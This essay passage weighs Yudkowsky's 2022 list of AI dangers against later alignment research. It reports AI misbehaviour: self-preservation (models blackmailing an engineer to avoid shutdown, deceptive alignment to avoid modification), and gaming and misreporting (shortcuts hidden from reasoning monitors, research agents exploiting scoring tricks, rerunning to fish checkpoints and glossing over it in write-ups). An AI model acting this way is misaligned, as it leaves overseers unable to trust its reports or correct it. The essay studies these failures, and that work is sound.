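| Making honesty the quickest strategy requires hard enough training tasks, and no proposal guarantees them | None | None |
| Bad actions may have no consequences that people can understand for many years | 29 | Partial |
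| An AI under pressure to answer quickly may search for a method that answers slowly | None | None |

Three of the ten overlap clearly, three partly and four hardly at all, so "about half" is fair. The closest match is the one about sensors. In item 19, Yudkowsky says no one knows a rule for webcam pictures that would guarantee that the world outside the webcam's view is safe, which is the same problem as the vault.

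The difficulties that Yudkowsky and Christiano describe about science overlap less than they first appear to. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI will understand things that people don't. Christiano's concern is that even if AI assistants could explain everything the powerful AI has learned, the explanation might take much more computing power than the learning did, and a company in a hurry would then skip it.

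As an example of the last row, suppose developers reward speed to discourage the human simulator, which needs a lot of computation for each answer. If the trained AI searches for a way to answer questions, the quickest search may find a slow method, because slow methods can be easier to find than fast ones. The reward would then favor a fast search rather than a fast method. Hubinger included nearly the same danger among the five that he thought Yudkowsky had left out.

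Whether the non-overlapping half matters more depends on what one plans to do. Several of these difficulties arise only in trying to train an honest reporter, so a reader who thinks that approach is hopeless can ignore them. The fifth row is harder to ignore. In item 20, Yudkowsky blames systematic mistakes by the people who rate an AI's answers, which suggests that careful enough raters would help a great deal. Christiano and his co-authors argued that the problem would remain even if the raters never made a mistake, and the 2026 theorem proves a version of this. Christiano's group knew Yudkowsky's work, and they went beyond his list on this point before he published the list.

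### The dispute over learned optimisation

Yudkowsky has also suggested, more broadly, that he is behind much of the work credited to others. In the discussion under the list, he remarked that most people may not realise how much of the field is himself "wearing various trenchcoats". The best test of this is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Hubinger compared the list with earlier writing and traced at least seven of the list's items to this paper.

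"Risks from Learned Optimization" is about AI systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own, which it calls mesa-optimizers. Developers choose an objective, and training adjusts the system until it scores well on that objective. A mesa-optimizer's goal is whatever happened to produce good scores, which may not be what the developers chose. The paper calls the task of matching the system's goal to the training objective "inner alignment", and the task of matching the training objective to what people want "outer alignment".

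Suppose developers reward an AI for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. An AI whose goal is to reach doors would behave the same during training as one whose goal is to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first would go to a door and the second would go to the red objects, with equal skill.

A worse case is an AI that understands the training objective and pursues it only to avoid modification. The paper gives an example with five runs, of which the first two are training. The developers want the AI to go to corner A, but it wants to go to corner B. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once in the five runs. If it goes to A in both training runs, training leaves its goal alone, and it can go to B in the remaining three. An AI that knows all this will therefore behave well until training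 ends.

Hubinger and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment" and give three conditions for it. The AI must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its program, be able to work out that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

The basic worry is older than the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. According to LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, Wei Dai raised a similar idea on the SL4 mailing list in 2003, Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Optimization daemons* probably dates from 2016, and Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about the idea while at MIRI. Yudkowsky's page describes how heavy optimisation can "crystallize" a system into a new optimizer, as natural selection did when it produced humans, and says that this might break alignment. The 2019 paper mentions this idea in a footnote, calls it potentially misleading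 because it came out of discussions of humans and evolution, and expresses a hope of replacing it.

The reader who thought Yudkowsky would see only a publishable version of "demons" was right about where the idea came from. That idea was that a trained system might acquire goals of its own. The paper added an account of what would have to be true for the system to hide those goals, so researchers can look for evidence of each condition in a real model. It also explains why some kinds of training might make the problem worse. For example, step-by-step training may produce a system that pursues a rough substitute for the objective before one that pursues the objective itself, because the substitute needs fewer working parts.

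The paper counts little in the field's favor by the standard of item 39, which is about noticing a danger unaided, but it counts a lot as new basic work on a danger that others had noticed. Dai's 2003 message also suggests that Yudkowsky wasn't necessarily the first to notice this danger.

Two machine learning papers mostly turned known worries into problems that people could test. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, including side effects and reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for instance, might shut off its own camera. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced something close to the red-door example. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the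 coin, the AI often ran past it to the end.

### Problems reported in 2025 and 2026

Researchers found some of the most useful recent results by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The training data contained nothing else objectionable. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, which shows that the effect depended on the code's supposed purpose as well as the code itself.

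The researchers hadn't been looking for this. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results, and most found the actual results very surprising. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he wouldn't have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training ties many kinds of good behaviour together, improving one might improve the others. In items 16 and 17 of his own list, he had argued that nobody can reliably choose which inner properties training produces. The result is consistent with that argument, but so are many other results, and his list gave nobody a reason to try this experiment.

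Google's accident in 2026 is a much better match. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

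A model can avoid such a penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, so the penalty reinforces both. Yudkowsky had predicted this in general terms four years before Google's staff measured it. He wrote in item 27 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He was discussing tools for reading a model's internal workings, but the same reasoning applies to a written record.

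Also in October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later models. Such reasoning is relevant to two of the three conditions for deceptive alignment, because it involves both an awareness of training and an interest in what happens after it. The 2019 paper forecast this more closely than anything in the 2022 list, where Yudkowsky warned about deception but didn't set out its conditions.

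Unlike in the standard story, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could equally preserve bad goals. A model that misunderstood its developers' wishes could resist correction while trying to follow them.

Researchers found the last of these problems by argument alone. Jan Kulveit, whose 15 principles Yudkowsky had called the best list so far in the corrigibility trial, described it with Raymond Douglas and others in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI gradually takes over these tasks, that need disappears, and people may lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. Christiano had described a related slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019).

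Nothing on the 2022 list is close to this. The list's central danger is an AI that kills everyone, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors describe a disaster that could happen even if each AI did what its owner asked. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this is a problem about institutions, not alignment, so he had no reason to include it. Even so, people who knew his work well found a serious danger that he hadn't pointed out to them.

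### Whether weak systems reveal problems in time

The pessimists' general reply to experimental findings is that experiments reveal a problem only after it has occurred. That does no harm while the systems are weak, but Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in dangerous ones. His example in item 14 is an AI with a real opportunity to overpower the people who run it. Researchers can simulate this situation in the laboratory and train the AI to behave well in it, but he expects such training to produce local patches that would almost certainly break in a much more intelligent system.

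Christiano disagrees with item 13. He thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. He grants that anyone who fails to solve deception won't notice the problems that come after it. But he says this makes little difference to the overall chance of success, because failing to solve deception is fatal anyway, and solving it lets people study everything else.

This works only if people can tell whether they have solved it. An AI that has stopped deceiving its developers and one that has become better at deceiving them may look the same, and the theorem about ELK shows why observing behaviour isn't guaranteed to tell them apart. Developers who wrongly believed they had succeeded would build stronger systems and study the remaining problems with an AI that was misleading them. Even developers who had succeeded might have little time for the remaining problems if AI was improving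 quickly.

The recent findings partly support each side. Emergent misalignment favours Christiano, because researchers found it with few resources in a system too weak to do much harm. Nobody had foreseen it, so insisting on foresight would not have helped. In Apollo's report, theory and experiment worked together, since the 2019 paper had described what to look for years before signs of it appeared in a model's reasoning. None of this shows how an AI would behave if it really could overpower its developers, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

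Google's accident is more awkward for the optimists because people had known about the danger for years, and training still went wrong in the way item 27 described. Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning useful as evidence, but it doesn't stop the model from taking shortcuts.

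## Whether most alignment research avoids the hard parts

Yudkowsky thinks the AI safety field spends most of its time on something other than serious problems, even though a few people in it find them. In item 38, he blames incentives that reward success on easy problems. Such incentives also affect who stays in the field, because a researcher who works on a lethal problem will probably fail and have little to show a funder. After some years, most of the people left are those who picked problems they could solve. This can happen without anyone being cynical, as long as funders and employers reward visible results and the most important problems yield few of them.

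Even if the field does fill up this way, its work may still be useful, because some easy problems still need solving. Suppose the hard problem is to tell whether a very capable AI is lying when nobody can check its answers. Getting a chatbot to admit that it doesn't know a phone number is easy and helps its users, but it probably doesn't help with the hard problem. Training a small model to keep a secret, then looking for the secret in the model's internal workings, is also fairly easy, but it may be a step towards the hard problem because the same method might work on a stronger model whose secrets nobody knows. Difficult work can also be irrelevant, since someone could spend years proving a theorem about a kind of AI that nobody will ever build.

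Critics say researchers are "streetlighting" when they choose a problem because they can make progress on it rather than because the solution is needed. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because that is where the light is. To support the charge, critics have to show both that researchers choose problems for their ease and that the problems that need solving are different ones.

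Christiano disputes much of Yudkowsky's list but accepts a good deal of this charge. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, and he connects this to people's tendency to do whatever research is most tractable. He thinks relatively few researchers work effectively on the technical problems that matter most for human survival. He also notes that researchers in other fields often pick problems just barely out of reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, so nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

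But he thinks Yudkowsky moves too quickly from the failure of one version of a technique to pessimism about all research on it. Even if today's tools for reading neural networks would fail on a dangerous AI, later researchers could change the details. Some work that looks like streetlighting could therefore be an early step toward tools that would work.

### What Soares means by the hard part

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares describes what he considers the hard part of alignment. He expects that at some point an AI will start to work well in areas far from its training, such as physics, biological engineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour will not carry over with its abilities. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

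His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so in the conditions they lived in. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they still wanted food and sex for their own sake, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Their abilities had extended to new areas, but their desires no longer led to what selection had favoured.

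Soares expects the same of AI because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Nothing comparable moves an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want, since it can use accurate thinking to pursue almost any goal. Greater ability also gives an AI reasons to override good habits. For example, once it understands that it can usually achieve more if it keeps running, it has a reason to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

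He imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that the staff describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to new areas, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful. The earlier tests were accurate, but only for the AI as it was when the staff ran them.

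Soares doesn't think this problem is extraordinarily difficult. He compares it to mastering a normal scientific field, and says he is pessimistic because almost nobody is trying.

### The plans he reviewed

In his next post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals. He wrote most of the review as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he didn't ask most of them to check it. He described everyone he criticised as commendable.

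One proposal was to train AIs to be truthful, so people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. Truthfulness is harder to define, because it depends on what the listener will understand and on which omissions are honest. He concluded that the proposal assumed the hard part was already solved.

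The person who wrote most of the alignment appendix to the paper on truthful AI largely agreed. The appendix had said that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties as other alignment work. The paper was partly about whether truthful AI would be a good aim for governance, regardless of what happened with alignment.

Soares also discussed ELK, the attempt to train a reporter that reveals what an AI knows. He thought that after the left turn an AI might gain most of its new abilities by accumulating knowledge, as humans did through culture, rather than through gradient descent. Developers might then be unable to train away bad behaviour quickly, and the reporter might be unable to read the AI's new concepts. He compared the reporter to a scanner that had decoded an ape's vision, which would be little help in following a human's thoughts about topology. If the reporter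 became clever enough to keep up, someone would have to align it as well.

A researcher on the ELK project answered that ELK was meant to help with outer alignment, not to solve the sharp left turn, which is mostly a problem of inner alignment.

The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo gave the most informative replies. Soares had merged them into one imaginary speaker who hoped that somewhat clever training would be enough. Shah agreed that the plans he considered hardly dealt with the sharp left turn, but he thought such a turn was unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the circumstances he did expect. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, and said he understood why Soares was worried but not why he was so confident.

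These replies support Soares's claim that few people were working on his problem, but they don't show that the others chose their problems because they were easier. Shah left the problem out because of how he expected AI to develop. If he is wrong about that, he has made a serious mistake, but different funding incentives might not have prevented it.

Much of the disagreement is about where an AI's new abilities will come from. If they come from training, each adjustment to the AI can improve its goals a little along with its skills, as Vivek Hebbar suggested to Soares. If they come mostly from what the AI learns and works out for itself between adjustments, developers have much less influence over its goals.

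Soares thought some work did address the hard part. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suspected that different minds form their concepts in a common format, which people could use to understand an AI's concepts. Soares expected this research to fail but said it would solve a big part of the problem if it succeeded. He also endorsed interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, though he thought its researchers aimed too low. He was slightly surprised by how many proposals had some bearing on the hard part. His main complaint was about how most researchers spent their time, which he based on his general impression rather than a count.

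### Whether the problem is clear enough to work on

In the discussion of Soares's review, Christiano objected that Soares relied on a rough intuition about what the hard part was. Christiano instead tries to find the hardest difficulty he can describe concretely and works on that, expecting others to appear later. He doesn't think the difficulty has to be mathematical, but he thinks researchers should be able to give examples of it, explain how it makes particular methods fail, and change their minds if it doesn't arise where they expected. He would find the sharp left turn more convincing if people had examined many plausible approaches and found that they all failed for that reason, but he didn't yet see such a pattern.

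Wentworth thought this method assumed that stating the problem properly was not the hard part. If it is, people who work only on problems they can already state will miss it. Christiano replied that he didn't require a formal statement and spent much of his time looking for arguments that his own plans would fail. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

Christiano's objection weakens the charge of avoidance, because it is unfair to accuse researchers of avoiding a problem if nobody can tell them what working on it would involve. When a reader of Soares's first post asked where to start, someone recommended mainly introductory material and was more confident in the existing descriptions of the problem than in any attempt to solve it.

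### Alice, Bob and Carol

By December 2024 Wentworth had given up hope that the field would soon improve. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that most AI safety researchers and activists were streetlighting, meaning that they worked on easy problems instead of the important ones. He wanted to explain how this had happened, not to prove it, and he referred doubtful readers to Soares's review and to his own series of posts on why popular proposals fail.

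He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, recognises that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AIs argue with each other and a person judges the arguments. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep funding him. If this happens often enough, the field will consist mostly of people like Bob.

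Wentworth concedes that under this selection model the easy problems could still be the right ones. Funders would prefer Bob even if debate turned out to be the key to alignment. The model explains why work on easy problems is common, but gives no reason to think they are the wrong problems. It also assumes that work on hard problems produces nothing to show, but the 2026 theorem about ELK is a tangible result.

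A similar process could affect which forecasts people believe. Wentworth describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to build AGI first and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is so hard that racing is out of the question, while the other's views allow for some racing. The executive adopts the second adviser's views, and the company gradually changes them to favor racing even more. If this happens in real companies, a forecast like Shah's could become popular for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Its popularity would then be poor evidence for it, but it could still be correct.

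Wentworth also thinks people turn away from hard problems before anyone rewards or punishes them. In his example, Carol also studies ELK. She notices that an AI that tampers with its sensors can make a problem undetectable, which rules out fixing it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without accurate sensor feedback. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to begin and goes back to something easier.

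Carol comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is still progress, or that near-term AIs will be able to do the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often, people like Carol never ask whether their work helps align a superintelligent AI, because their friends and colleagues treat it as useful.

Many people will recognise this behaviour in themselves, but a researcher could also reach any of Carol's first three conclusions after careful thought. Wentworth says someone who loses one rationalisation will promptly find another. If he treats every stated reason as a rationalisation, he can't distinguish Carol from someone who thought about the hard problem for a year and made a defensible choice.

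### Objections to Wentworth's argument

A LessWrong reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was researchers correctly preferring tractable problems. Suppose a researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem that certainly matters, and a 50% chance of solving another that has a 10% chance of mattering. Working on the easier problem gives a 5% chance of a useful result, compared with 1% for the harder one.

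That calculation can mislead if survival depends on somebody solving the hard problem. The easier result may then be useful only if someone else solves the hard problem, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody will. One defender of theoretical research argued more moderately that work on present-day systems was valuable, but that so many people were now doing it that an extra researcher would contribute more to theory.

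Leo Gao, who works on interpretability, argued that most work in every field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, contribute nothing towards AGI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth accepted that most work is poor in every field but complained that in alignment the most popular work was poor too. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI, where many academics disliked the language model GPT-2 and almost nobody at first noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger.

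Gao's comparison shows that a field can be full of weak work and still progress. It is less reassuring about alignment, because anyone can tell that a language model has improved by using it, but nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligent AI. Gao and Wentworth did agree that interpretability might be on the right path. Wentworth thought it could plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as seemed likely.

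Other readers objected that Wentworth was guessing at people's motives instead of refuting their research. The reviewer who defended tractable problems called this "armchair psychologizing". A commenter complained that critics like Wentworth kept repeating their general concern, often apparently without reading the papers. In this commenter's experience, researchers were often willing to change direction when someone explained a criticism in terms of their own work. That is evidence against the flinching model, which predicts that they would look for another excuse. Wentworth had recently written a detailed critique of AI control, the study of how to stop an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and he expected almost nobody to do anything useful as a result.

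He blamed the field's condition mainly on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The clubs, he wrote, mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lack the skill to make progress on the core problems, and he would rather recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc. The same reviewer also said he was wrong about the technical background of researchers in the MATS training programme, but gave no figures.

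A more favourable reviewer found both of his models insightful but doubted that everyone must confront the hard problem directly. The reviewer thought that people with good judgement can do great alignment work by following their curiosity. If so, even researchers may not know which of their own projects are steps towards the hard problem.

### What researchers work on

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on various lines of research, counting two half-time researchers as one. It estimates 100 to 200 people for *Reverse engineering*, which covers attempts to work out how neural networks compute their answers, and another 30 to 60 for *Other interpretability*. These are substantial numbers for a kind of research that both Soares and Wentworth respect. By comparison, Soares in 2022 counted three to six people on the theoretical work he favoured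 at MIRI.

Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious in their research, a change that a head count doesn't show. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, and measures progress with experiments on substitute tasks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully and now concentrates more on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

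Item 38 would lead one to expect such changes, but the teams may have had good reasons for them. Lindsey explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that people need to investigate real incidents, such as AI attacks on outside computer systems. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, a programme that needs decades may be a poor choice even for someone who cares only about the hard part. Wentworth's own estimate that interpretability would need ten times as long supports this.

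In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say they chose problems on which they could measure success. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

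Public tests exist for these failures but not for harder problems such as ELK. Chen and his co-authors also argue that automating research is safer when an objective test can catch the AI's mistakes, which is a good reason to begin with problems that have one. But this means AI is speeding up the research that was already easiest to check, so the harder problems may fall further behind unless people use the time they save to work on them.

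### Whether good behaviour carries over

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic were studying something close to Soares's question of whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a failure in the company's Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

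The obvious remedy was to train a model on similar scenarios in which an AI resists the temptation. About 10,000 examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These are much less like the test, because the AI is never tempted itself, but they worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In one step, Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved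 AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic had already released a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was trained on scenarios like the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. This is a small example of what item 38 describes, a success on a measurable problem that leaves the real problem unsolved. But the researchers noticed the failure, published it and looked for a better method, which Yudkowsky's account of the field gives little reason to expect.

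In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. The result fits Soares's view that training on good behaviour doesn't settle what an AI will value. Training on such documents gives developers another way to influence those values.

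These methods haven't made alignment training reliable. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some kinds of training generalize much better than others.

Yudkowsky's critics can point out that a leading company now studies how alignment generalises and reports its own failures. Soares can reply that he expected this kind of progress, since in 2022 he predicted that AIs would improve on various measures of alignment before the left turn and that this would create a false sense of security. The problem he considers hard is keeping an AI aligned as it becomes far more capable, whereas Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested whether good behaviour carried over to new situations. They did check that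 the improvement lasted through further training, but that training aimed to make the model harmless, which is a much easier test than training it to be more capable.

The paper acknowledges that its methods may work less well on more capable models. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, had made a similar distinction a few months earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones.

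## Whether the field can recognise real progress

Anthropic's researchers could measure how much their training reduced blackmail, but not whether it brought anyone closer to aligning an AI far more capable than its developers. Yudkowsky thinks the whole field is in this position, which is why he says in item 38 that it lacks a recognition function for telling real progress from imitations.

A field can recognise real progress without everyone agreeing. Its members only need to be right often enough that, over the years, good ideas gain people and money and bad ones lose them.

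Items 38 and 40 both depend on the premise that alignment has no such function. Yudkowsky expects a billion dollars to produce noise, but that noise would do lasting harm only if nobody could filter it out. Likewise, hiring geniuses from other fields would be hopeless only if nobody could tell which of them had succeeded.

### How other fields find out

Colleagues or a computer program can check a mathematician's proof, and engineers learn whether a bridge is strong enough when traffic crosses it. But an alignment method for an AI that could kill everyone gets its decisive test only on the first critical try. Every earlier test uses a weaker system, so someone has to argue that the result will carry over. In the version of his list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky adds that no authority can tell researchers which problems are the key ones, and that a scientific education leaves most people unprepared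 to work without one.

Experts can be poor judges even in fields with quick feedback. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted. Machine learning advanced anyway, because other people could use a new method and see whether it worked. Alignment researchers have less chance to correct misjudgements this way.

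### The argument over checking

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that people can judge research they couldn't have produced, because "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number could take more than a lifetime, but a computer can check a proposed pair instantly by multiplying them.

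He also thinks researchers can learn a lot before the first critical try. They have small-scale models of alignment failures, interpretability standards that current tools don't meet, and unanswered theoretical questions. In each case they can see when they have failed and try again.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide information, but argues that people can't check the output of a mind that outthinks them. In item 36 he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. In item 30 he argues that any plan powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI would similarly depend on facts people don't know, so they couldn't work out all its effects in advance.

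The person from the thirteenth century could still switch the machine on and feel the air. People can often check what something does without knowing why it works, and Christiano's argument requires only that. But they have to be able to try the thing safely, and it has to behave during the trial as it normally would. People can't safely try a plan that could kill everyone, and a trial would mislead them about an AI that behaves well only while they are watching.

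Christiano and Yudkowsky also have different AI outputs in mind. Yudkowsky is mostly thinking of a superintelligent AI's plan for acting on the world. Christiano includes contributions to alignment research, and he expects AI systems to make useful ones before they are catastrophically dangerous. People could divide such a contribution into separate claims and test some of them on small models, but they couldn't confirm the most important claim this way, that the method will keep working on a much more capable AI.

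People could also ask AIs to help with the checking. Yudkowsky objects in item 35 that a clever enough AI could strike a bargain with its checker, for example by promising half the universe to any AI that approves its design. Christiano replies that developers needn't rely on what the checker wants, because they can keep training until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. That might prevent the bargain, but someone still has to decide which objections are compelling.

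Christiano concedes that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that commercial failure therefore won't force them to solve it in time. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

### Proofs, experiments, arguments and predictions

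Christiano's argument is strongest for proofs. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, even if the author is a fraud or an untrustworthy AI. The difficulty is in turning a worry about AI into a theorem. The 2026 theorem about eliciting latent knowledge applies to systems that fit certain definitions, and a reader can accept the whole proof while doubting that a real neural network fits them.

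Experiments are nearly as good for claims about the systems researchers test, since others can repeat the experiments and vary the conditions. Yudkowsky's objection becomes stronger as claims extend beyond those systems. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on blackmail tests were a poor guide to its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

Someone checking a conceptual argument has no program to run or measurement to repeat. Even so, people often find it easier to recognise a good counterexample than a good solution. In the diamond example, a reader can see why the careful robber defeats a particular training method without being able to invent a better one. A field might therefore become good at rejecting bad proposals but still be unable to tell when a remaining proposal will work. It might also reject too many proposals, if its members mistake repairable flaws for fatal ones.

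Christiano compares such disputes to disputes in mathematics. A mathematician may develop excellent intuitions by proving many theorems, but when two experienced mathematicians disagree about a new one, they look for a proof. He thinks Yudkowsky should likewise turn his intuitions into explicit arguments. The advice is reasonable, but alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent of a proof. Soares and Christiano couldn't even agree whether Soares had described his central problem clearly enough to work on.

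Yudkowsky's case is strongest for predictions about future systems, because these are the hardest to check in time. In item 43 he complains that people answer warnings about later dangers by saying they will have to wait for experimental evidence. Waiting doesn't help if the evidence is the disaster itself. But the same lack of feedback also counts against his own confidence. Christiano says Yudkowsky's record is impossible to assess because his predictions are mostly about a later stage of AI development.

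### AI research with an answer key

AI systems now produce alignment research themselves, so companies have a practical reason to care who can judge it. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving nine Claude agents a problem modelled on the position of people who supervise an AI smarter than themselves. A small language model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger one has to learn from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers:

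PGR = (larger model's result − small model's result) / (larger model's result with correct labels − small model's result)

A score of 0 means no improvement over the small model, and 1 means the wrong labels did no harm. In one task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

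The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In a coding task, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models were right more often. The researchers spotted these tricks and used only the chatbot task for the main search. They then tried one of the agents' best methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's production training system. The gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

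In the experiment, the researchers knew the correct labels and hid them from the agents. People supervising a superhuman AI would not have correct labels to check against, which is why the problem matters. Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good tests. If so, people still have to recognise whether a test measures the right thing.

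Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten known alignment failures, took more precautions. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and couldn't change the description afterwards. Another AI compared the paper with the code, and the researchers kept one test hidden from the agents. These precautions make it harder to mistake luck or cheating for a discovery. The researchers also found that methods developed against just one test didn't work more generally, so the agents needed several.

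Chen and colleagues don't treat their comparison of the agents with human experts as a direct contest, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores and the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas at all. The agents' reported result was also the best of about 150 attempts.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes.

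On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but that a person would need to check all such research carefully.

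A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. It didn't credit the method, but the researchers noticed that it had searched the code for the method's initials.

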